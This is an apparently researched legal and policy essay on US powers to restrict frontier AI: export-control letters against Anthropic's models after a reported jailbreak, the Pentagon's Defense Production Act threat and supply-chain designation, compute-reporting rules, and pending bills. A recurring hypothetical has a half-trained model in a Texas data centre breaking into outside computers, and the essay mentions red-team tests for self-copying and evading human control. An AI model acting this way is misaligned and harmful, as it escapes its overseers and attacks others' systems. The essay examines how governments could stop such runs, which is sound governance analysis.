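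The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, gaining some of the original's abilities without copying its weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds that, with older software, companies may give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it would be a better reason to cap heavy use than to ban even a single question.

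| Person | What Anthropic provides | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory in Berlin | A copy of the weights | Yes |
| A German engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco | The weights, for her work | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A customer in Berlin | Answers | Doubtful |
| A German student in Boston | Answers | Very doubtful |
| A German with permanent US residence in Boston | Answers | No, because the rules do not treat her as foreign |

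Lutnick's letter covered the first four people. The department has a firm legal basis only for covering those who receive model weights, and almost none of Anthropic's customers do.

Congress has not clearly filled the gap. Rozenshtein notes that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, which is why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January. The diffusion rule's entry for model weights would not have covered a model's answers, even if the Trump administration had been enforcing the rule.

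The essay suggests that Anthropic could have defended itself by invoking the exemption for widely distributed software. That defence also looks weak, because the company had distributed the model's answers but not the software.

To use IEEPA instead, the President would have needed a declared emergency that covered the situation and a way around the law's exemption for information, even though the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services under IEEPA.

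### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address suggests where a user is, but doesn't show their nationality. Guessing also risked large fines. If the department counted each foreign user as a separate violation, the 2018 Act's $300,000 fine would expose Anthropic to $300 million for missing 1,000 of them, and it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

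The problem was harder with business customers, because many companies build AI models into their own software, which sends requests automatically on behalf of employees and contractors. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that such indirect use could also count as a deemed export. To keep serving these customers, Anthropic would have had to rely on each one to check the nationality of its own staff.

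Anthropic might have been able to keep serving a few American customers who could vouch for all their users, and Reddie suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Lutnick's second letter shows that he could have written a narrower order. In it he approved named organisations, including their foreign employees, so nobody had to separate staff by nationality. Approving customers by name works for a few hundred institutions but not for a product open to the public.

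If Anthropic had been able to separate American users from foreign ones perfectly, the order would have done little about the reported flaw within the United States. It would have shut out the British government's testers but let an American criminal keep using Fable with the jailbreak unrepaired. The order protected people from American attackers only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written.

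The shutdown also cut off people who were using the models for defence. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, called the order "baffling", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Close allies had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical computer systems, and lost access while the administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China.

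A rule that restricts only foreigners would be even less useful before release. If the half-trained model in the Texas data centre were breaking into outside computers on day 60, a similar letter could make the developer send its foreign engineers home, but the American engineers could continue the training run.

### The case for speed and the case for a statute

Fable had been public for three days when Lutnick wrote his letter. If a jailbreak really does give attackers a new capability, a government cannot wait months for public comment on a draft rule. The "is informed" letter took the model away from foreigners, and in practice from everyone, in one evening. Sacks also said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they issued the export order as a last resort after it refused.

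In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for compulsory outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release in an essay published on 10 June. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism.

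Anthropic's main argument is strong, even though the company has an interest in a slower and more demanding process after the withdrawal of its product. No developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak, so if one narrow failure is enough to remove a model, officials could remove any model they chose. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

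A statute would need a more precise standard, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. Congress could let officials act only above a certain score, but it should not leave the scoring to these companies, because they sell the models.

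War on the Rocks makes a related criticism of the June episode, that private companies' unverified claims can determine public decisions. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and develops its own models. That does not make its report wrong, but officials should have been able to show that someone independent had checked it.

The need to act quickly did not justify leaving the order unexplained or without an end date. Lutnick could have sent the same letter on Friday evening and published his reasons the following week, but six days later members of Congress were still asking for the factual basis. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models,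 with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. A future President could still misuse such a power, but developers would have a written standard to cite when challenging it in court.

### Voluntary review after the letter

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners and shared their identities with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release of the model.

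OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, as Heath had predicted the largest developers would. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in Trump's June order. His testimony is the best evidence for Conner's view, because the official who controls export licences was openly using them to back a voluntary scheme.

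The GPT-5.6 case gives less support to Heath's fear of indefinite control. Twelve days passed between the limited launch and the reported approval, well under the 30 days the order allows for government review. But OpenAI had no published test to pass, and officials had no deadline to respond.

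## Compelled supply: the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic

In June 2026 the government stopped Anthropic from serving its customers. Four months earlier it had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company serve the Pentagon on terms Anthropic had refused.

### How a priority order works

Under section 101(a) of the Act, the President need only deem a priority order necessary or appropriate for national defence. Congress defined national defence to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, aid to foreign militaries, emergency preparedness, the protection and repair of critical infrastructure, and "any directly related activity". This definition covers an AI model that helps plan air strikes, as well as one that looks for software flaws in a water company's computers. The President's finding is hard to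 challenge because the word "deems" makes the President's own opinion the test.

Presidents have delegated the power to departments, and the Commerce Department's rules cover most industrial goods and services. A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a priority order, or 10 if the order has the highest rating. If it accepts, it must delay other customers' orders where necessary, and the Act protects it from their claims for damages. It must also pass the priority on to its suppliers. An AI developer that needed more chips to fill a Pentagon order would place a priority order with its cloud company, which would have to put that order first.

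A company may refuse on a few grounds, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise:

- The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has sold none in the past two years.

Wilfully disobeying the Defense Production Act is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a large AI developer, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

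Most priority orders are routine. The Pentagon estimates that it places about 300,000 a year. In January 2001, Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush used the Act, together with a natural gas law, to make suppliers keep selling gas to a nearly bankrupt California utility. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, disaster officials used priority orders to help repair Puerto Rico's electricity grid, and in April 2020 the health department used one to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors. Officials faced a crisis in all three cases, but the Act did not require them to declare one.

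### The dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of one of Anthropic's lawsuits in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

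In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

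Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to reply, though a priority order would normally have allowed at least two weeks.

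Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) observed in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat. Trump still threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out.

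### Two things the Pentagon could have demanded

Hegseth never issued an order, so no court has decided what the Act would have let him demand. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers two demands the Pentagon could have made: that Anthropic supply the existing model without its contractual limits, or that it retrain Claude to remove the limits built into the model itself.

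The government's case for the first demand is that only the contract would change, because Claude would keep the same weights and abilities. The facts in Lin's ruling help this case, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon and could not see how the military used the model.

Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them, so the Pentagon was asking for something the company does not supply. It could also cite the rule about regular terms of sale. Anthropic had already dropped many of its usual terms for the military, which weakens this argument, but it had never dropped these two restrictions. The Commerce Department could have overridden both grounds for refusal. Rozenshtein thinks the law slightly favours the government, mainly because the Act also lets the President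 allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary.

Retraining looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, notes that some agencies think they can make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make, but he argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. General Motors was ordered to make ventilators, which it does not ordinarily make, but it had already started voluntarily, so its case does little to settle the question. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, which could describe retraining a model.

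In the closest court case, a New York magistrate judge refused in 2016 to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, because the government was relying on an old statute that only fills gaps in the courts' powers. The Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. It would still face the major questions doctrine, because Congress clearly meant to let presidents direct production, but whether it also meant to let them redesign a company's product is much less clear.

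Anthropic could also raise a First Amendment defense. If a developer's training decisions are editorial choices, an order to remove its limits on surveillance and weapons would compel it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that some algorithmic selection of content is protected speech, though several justices questioned how far that protection goes. The argument has little force against the first demand, because changing a contract does not change how the model was trained. It may be weak even against a demand for retraining, since few people would take a model's output on a classified military network for Anthropic's own opinion.

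Forced retraining also has practical problems. The priority power does not extend to employment contracts, so the government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude but could not order its researchers to stay and do the work. The Pentagon would also have to trust a model that an unwilling company had just rebuilt for it.

Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply with a formal order under protest and ask a judge to suspend it within days. He also pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone made the company give in. The threat failed with Anthropic, but other developers saw it. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work the day after the designation. It claimed to have kept limits much like Anthropic's, but the published wording may let the government change them.

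### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first such designation of an American company. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March and got opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
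|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the company | None required | Normally 30 days, with an exception for urgent cases |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
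| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the designation and both February orders on 26 March, and in August ruled against the government on almost every claim. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, which does not include a company openly insisting on its contract terms. The government's lawyers admitted that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

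The Washington court was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a conflict.

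In September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more. The judges said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the other statute. Their reading of the law depended heavily on the phrase "otherwise manipulate", which they took to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

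That definition is very broad, since every software company arranges and controls the design of its product, and most limit its use. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports. Her reading is better, because the words just before "otherwise manipulate" describe hostile acts. But the difference between the statutes does not fully explain why the courts disagreed, since the majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims that Lin had accepted.

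On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work, but other agencies can keep using it.

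### Can a company be both indispensable and a security risk?

At the same meeting, Hegseth threatened both a Defense Production Act order and the designation. He would have had to treat Claude as something national defence needed to justify the order, but as a danger to national defence to justify the designation. Lin counted this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, and Endrias and Rozenshtein argued that the government could not coherently hold both positions. They pointed out that Hegseth was willing to leave Claude on military networks for six more months, and that American forces reportedly used it in strikes on Iran hours after Trump's ban.

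The two positions are compatible in principle. A country can depend on a foreign supplier for its gas and regard that dependence as a security risk, which grows with its need for the gas. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a similar argument about Claude in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that courts should review national security claims, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer filed a brief supporting the government, and Rozenshtein filed one supporting Anthropic.

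Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, a commander might have to wait for Anthropic's permission in the middle of an operation, which would be a good reason to choose another supplier.

It is much weaker evidence of sabotage. Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot change it or switch it off, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before they use it. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it couldn't, the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings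 are hard to inspect.

Michael's own conduct does not suggest much fear either. On 4 March, two days after he wrote the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The Justice Department later told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A government that expected Anthropic to sabotage Claude would probably not allow that.

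The facts about Claude did not change between 24 February and 3 March, yet Hegseth was ready to find either that the military needed it or that it posed a supply chain risk. Section 101(a) would not have prevented the first finding, because it requires only that he deem an order necessary or appropriate. The supply chain statutes require more, including a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth signed that finding, but Lin found nothing to show that anyone had considered the alternatives.

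### Using government orders to shut other customers out

A priority order cannot forbid a developer from serving the public, but it might have that effect if the government bought all the developer's capacity. Suppose a developer serves its customers on 100,000 rented chips, and officials want the public to lose access to the model for 90 days. They could place a priority order for the chips' full capacity over that period. At $2 per chip per hour, the computing alone would cost $432 million.

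Officials could spend only money that Congress had provided. The Commerce Department's rules also forbid them from using priority orders to get more than they need, or to get it earlier than they need it, so they could not buy capacity this way and leave it idle. But they could probably find real work for the chips. Checking all the government's software for security flaws, for example, could occupy a very large number of them, and a judge would be reluctant to say how much checking national defence requires.

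The developer could argue that the order really controls the civilian market, for which the Act requires the additional findings about scarcity, or that the stated purpose was a pretext. Lin accepted a pretext argument partly because Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic on social media before anyone prepared the formal reasons. A more discreet official would leave much less evidence. The developer's simplest response might be to rent more chips and keep serving the public, which the order would not prohibit.

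The same method might stop the training run in Texas, because priority orders do not depend on any foreign connection. On day 60, the Pentagon could order the use of all 100,000 of the cloud company's chips for the remaining 56 days, at a cost of about $269 million. The company would have to fill that order first, which would stop the run.

The order might not stop the half-trained model soon enough. The cloud company could take two or three weeks to answer it, while the model kept breaking into outside computers. If the developer owned the chips and had never rented them out, it could refuse the order unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise.

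## Training compute: the 2023 reporting order and the power to allocate

Officials can't stop a training run they don't know about. Under the Commerce Department's draft cloud rule, they would not have learned about the run in Texas, because the developer is American. President Biden covered American developers in another part of the order that called for the rule, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. That part relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which requires no foreign connection or declared emergency.

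### What developers had to report

In section 4.2(a) of the order (Federal Register, 2023), Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from two groups. Companies developing the most capable models, or showing an intent to develop them, had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, and how they protected the runs and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, including any tests of whether it could help people obtain biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself. Anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

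Biden defined the models that worried him partly by what they could do, such as help non-experts make weapons, automate hacking or evade human control. Nobody can test a model for those abilities before it exists, so he set thresholds based on computing, which applied until the department wrote its own:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations
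- a cluster in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second

The order set the cluster threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second but didn't specify whether to count 8-bit or 16-bit operations. Roughly 50,500 of Nvidia's H200 chips reach the threshold if 8-bit operations are counted. Counting 16-bit operations would double the number of chips needed, because the H200 performs about half as many of them per second.

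On 26 January 2024, the department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports on the past quarter and the company's plans for the next six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* shows that the draft kept the 10²⁶ and 10²⁰ figures but raised the connection speed to 300 gigabits per second. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to keep reporting until it filed seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them.

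President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. He did not change the underlying power, and the department still uses it for industry surveys. Newsroom America lists one, announced in November 2026, of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing in the defence industry. A future President could require the AI reports again with a new order.

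### Twenty-nine days to the threshold

Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a cluster never reaches its theoretical maximum. If a cluster rated at 10²⁰ operations per second achieves 40% of that, it reaches the model threshold in about a month:

10²⁰ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

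The chips in Texas sustain 10²⁰ operations per second, so they would pass 10²⁶ operations on day 12 of their 116-day run. The 29-day cluster would cross the lower biological threshold in 42 minutes, and 100 of the Texas chips, far too few to count as a large cluster, would cross it in 12 days.

A report filed when a model passes the threshold therefore comes too late to keep anyone from training a model of that size. The company's report on its plans is more useful. If the Texas run were due to start on 1 January and the developer had settled its plans by the end of September, its report for that quarter would have given officials about three months' warning. If the developer changed its plans in October, officials might have learned of the run only as it began.

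Officials would have needed most of that warning, because a company can take about three weeks to answer a priority order. They would have had to issue the order by about day 8 to stop the 29-day cluster before it reached 10²⁶, and more than a week before training started to stop the Texas run.

Quarterly reports would also have been too slow to warn of an emergency. If the half-trained model began breaking into outside computers on day 60 (1 March in this example), the quarter would not end for another 30 days. The department could demand answers sooner, but only if it already suspected something. Biden also attached no consequence to crossing the threshold, so a company that reported a planned run of 10²⁷ operations could start it without permission.

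### The dispute over peacetime reporting

The department's legal basis was section 705, in Title VII of the DPA. It lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" if he considers it necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the Act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

The department argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software increasingly build AI into their products. It needed to know how many companies could supply advanced models, and whether those models were reliable enough for military work and safe from tampering. It also wanted to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

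In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argues that Biden exceeded his authority under the Act. Section 705 lets the President collect information to administer the Act, which is meant to keep defence supplies available. Past presidents used the Act to address shortages of goods such as minerals and masks, but AI was not in short supply. Mehra thinks the reports were really meant to prepare for future regulation, and that a court might have applied the major questions doctrine because compliance could be expensive. She would accept a narrower order tied to identifiable threats and concrete defence needs, such as one requiring developers to train models to counter attacks on military networks.

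The government had the better textual argument. Congress authorised industry studies without requiring a shortage, and a department can hardly find out whether the defence industry will have reliable AI without asking the companies that make it. Mehra relies heavily on passages about discrimination, labelling and displaced workers from other parts of the order, while Section 4.2(a) itself refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI also considers two common objections "legally dubious": that the DPA covers production and not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency.

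Mehra's suspicion about motive is harder to dismiss. The department said it needed the results of biological weapons tests partly to decide whether to invest in the defence industry, which is an odd reason for what looks like a safety check. The reporting requirement was also unusual because it ran indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys collected information once. The department's last published assessment of American AI dated from 1994. President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 that peacetime use of section 705 would intrude on the owners and workers of American businesses. His remark doesn't bind a court, but a permanent reporting system is closer to what he feared than a single survey is.

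The department defended the reports as a way to secure supply, which also made them harder to use for stopping a training run. It said the reports would help it decide whether to stimulate model development, support particular kinds of model or invest in defences. A developer could have quoted those statements in court if officials had then used its reports to stop a run.

### The power to allocate

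Section 101(a)(2) of the DPA lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in the manner, on the conditions and to the extent he considers necessary or appropriate to promote national defence. AI chips are materials, cloud computing is a service and a data centre is a facility. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Baker (2021) calls the language broad "if not breathtaking" and suspects that its breadth makes presidents hesitate to use it.

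Baker wrote that the government appeared not to have used the power since the Korean War, except to reserve civilian aircraft for military use. But in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to bar companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. The government can therefore use allocation to forbid a sale, though in this case it did so because American hospitals needed the scarce goods.

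Under section 101(b), the President may control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs for it cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship in that market. President Trump made both findings for medical supplies in 2020.

Neither finding required by section 101(b) concerns danger, so a President may ration chips because the country is short of them, but not because of what someone might build with them. If chips became plentiful, he would lose that power, even if the models trained on them had become far more dangerous. A bill now before Congress would change section 101(b).

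The hardship finding would be difficult to make for AI chips. If the Pentagon needed 10,000 of them, it could get them with priority orders, and most other buyers would barely notice. The President could honestly make the finding only if defence needs were so large that priority orders alone would cause real hardship, perhaps during a major war that had also cut off supplies from Taiwan.

Government lawyers would have a weak argument if they claimed that cloud computing is exempt because it is a service and section 101(b) mentions only a "material". The Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use, which fits the rental of chips fairly well, and the executive order that delegates these powers also covers "applicable services". The lawyers would have a stronger argument for avoiding the findings if the order were aimed at one company, since moving chips within a single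 data centre does not control their general distribution. The statute therefore gives less protection to a developer that officials have singled out than to the market as a whole.

The delegating order also limits officials acting for the President. Baker explains that they may use the power only to support programmes that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate for national defence. To allocate the Texas chips, an official would have to name a programme that the allocation supported.

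Baker argued in a CSET publication that allocation is better suited to "a moment of emergency", such as a war or an AI breakthrough that gave another country a decisive advantage. In both examples the United States would probably want more computing for its own AI. Baker urged the government to settle the scope of the power in advance, because he expected companies to challenge it on grounds including free speech, property rights and the power's long disuse. This advice is sensible, because a developer facing an order on day 60 would raise all these objections at once.

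### Moving the chips or only stopping the run

An allocation that met a modest defence need would barely slow the Texas run, and officials would have to take every chip to stop it. If the Pentagon took 10,000 of the 100,000 chips on day 60, the remaining work would take 62 days instead of 56.

Officials could try to find users for all of them. The government need not be the customer under an allocation, so officials could direct the cloud company to serve hospitals and power companies first while those organisations looked for the flaws that the model was exploiting. Protecting critical infrastructure counts as national defence, so the order would probably be lawful if the work was real and needed that much computing, even if officials were also glad to see the training run stop.

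An order to leave the chips idle is much harder to justify. The government would argue that the statute lets the President allocate chips "to such extent" as he thinks necessary, which could mean none at all for a developer whose model is attacking power companies. The Commerce Department's rules support this argument, because they allow an allocation order to require a company to stop or reduce production, or to prohibit the use of selected facilities.

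The developer would answer that allocating something means distributing it, and that nobody receives anything when the chips sit idle. The same Commerce rules also reserve allocation for two situations, neither of which a dangerous training run creates: when supplies are too short for priority orders to meet defence needs, or when those orders would severely disrupt the normal economy.

Both sides could cite an episode from World War II. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered the country's nonessential gold mines to close, using wartime powers much like those Congress later put in the DPA. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners no compensation. The government could point out that officials had shut down a lawful industry, but they did so to move miners and equipment to copper and other metals needed for the war. Stopping the Texas run would serve a similar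 purpose only if someone needed its chips for defence.

The developer has the better reading of the statute. Congress granted this power so that the government could direct scarce resources towards defence, so an order can stop a training run as a side effect of meeting a defence need, but probably not as its only purpose. The government's position would be strongest on day 60, when an attack was under way and a judge would be reluctant to let the run resume, and weakest before training began, when officials had only a prediction about what the model might do.

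The Institute for Law & AI describes another approach, in which the government would order companies that failed its safety conditions to prioritise other work over developing dangerous models. The order would have to specify the other work and explain why defence required it. An order that allowed any work except training would effectively ban training. The major questions doctrine would also weigh against this approach.

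Officials could also try to allocate the data centre's electricity, but they would still have to show that somebody else needed it for defence. They might first have to settle a dispute among themselves. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) sends some energy disputes between cabinet secretaries to the National Energy Dominance Council, and also to the National Security Council if they involve military operations or defence infrastructure.

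The original DPA gave officials a more direct power, to requisition property under Title II, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The group also notes that the Act lapsed from October through November 2025. During a lapse, officials could use neither the reporting power nor the allocation power. The latest extension keeps the Act in force only as long as a temporary spending law, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

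No federal statute plainly lets an official halt a domestic training run because the model is dangerous, apart from the doubtful use of the wire power during a war or threat of war. The Institute for Law & AI gives a similar short answer, "no", to the broader question of whether existing laws could be used to track and license frontier AI.

### A pause that depends on new law

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set size anywhere in the world. Manufacturers would build limits into the chips, such as a cap on total operations or a licence the chip needs to keep working. Governments would register chips, check who buys them and audit data centres. The proposal includes seizing chips or fining data centres if an unauthorised run takes place.

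They chose compute as the trigger because officials can measure it before a model exists, while tests of a finished model may miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed limit would let increasingly capable models fall below it. They therefore want regulators to revise the limit regularly, using broad capability tests to measure what models trained with a given amount of compute can now do.

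Al Ramiah and colleagues assume an international agreement backed by export controls, production quotas and licences, rather than use of the DPA. They acknowledge that the political will and some of the hardware do not exist yet. Export controls would not affect the Texas developer, and a production quota would leave the developer's 100,000 chips running. To stop that run, the government would need a domestic licensing law or a legal duty to fit the chips with working limits, and Congress has enacted neither.

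## Two bills of 2026 that would set new triggers

In 2026, members of Congress proposed two bills that would change when officials can act. One would keep the Defense Production Act (DPA) as a general tool but require a declared emergency for some uses. The other would let officials shut down an AI system after it had failed in one of several ways the bill describes. Neither had become law by early December.

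### What the DPA bill would change

Three Republicans and two Democrats introduced the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, on 25 February, the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a DPA order. The bill mainly renews an expiring law, so the timing is probably a coincidence. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April. The Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), found no matching Senate bill as of 13 August.

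The committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would make three changes to section 101, which contains the powers to place priority orders and to allocate:

- The President would have to deem an order "necessary" to promote the national defence. Today "necessary or appropriate" is enough.
- Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he would need a national emergency that he had declared, a natural disaster that he had declared under the main disaster relief law, or a public health emergency determined by the Health Secretary. He would still have to find that the material was scarce and that defence needs could not otherwise be met without hardship.
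- Such control could last a year. The President could add up to 180 days by reporting to Congress, personally, that defence required it.

The first change would give a company slightly stronger grounds to object. A developer in Anthropic's position could ask why the Pentagon needed Claude when OpenAI had agreed to do classified work. But the bill keeps the word "deem", so the test would still be the President's own opinion.

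Presidents readily form such opinions. In April 2026 President Trump determined, under another part of the DPA, that natural gas capacity was "critical to sustaining United States defense operations". Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department cited that determination in October when it announced $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. A Republican congressman in a close race joined the announcement.

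### Does every order need an emergency?

The new emergency condition would sit in section 101(b), which restricts the use of the powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". Like the existing findings, the condition would apply only to that use. On this reading, the Pentagon could still give priority to its own order for missile parts, chips or a model without any emergency.

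The Congressional Research Service reads the bill much more broadly, as barring the President from invoking Title I except to address one of the three kinds of emergency. It similarly reads current law as barring any use of Title I without a finding of scarcity. If that reading of current law were right, the Pentagon would need such a finding for each of the roughly 300,000 priority orders it places in a year.

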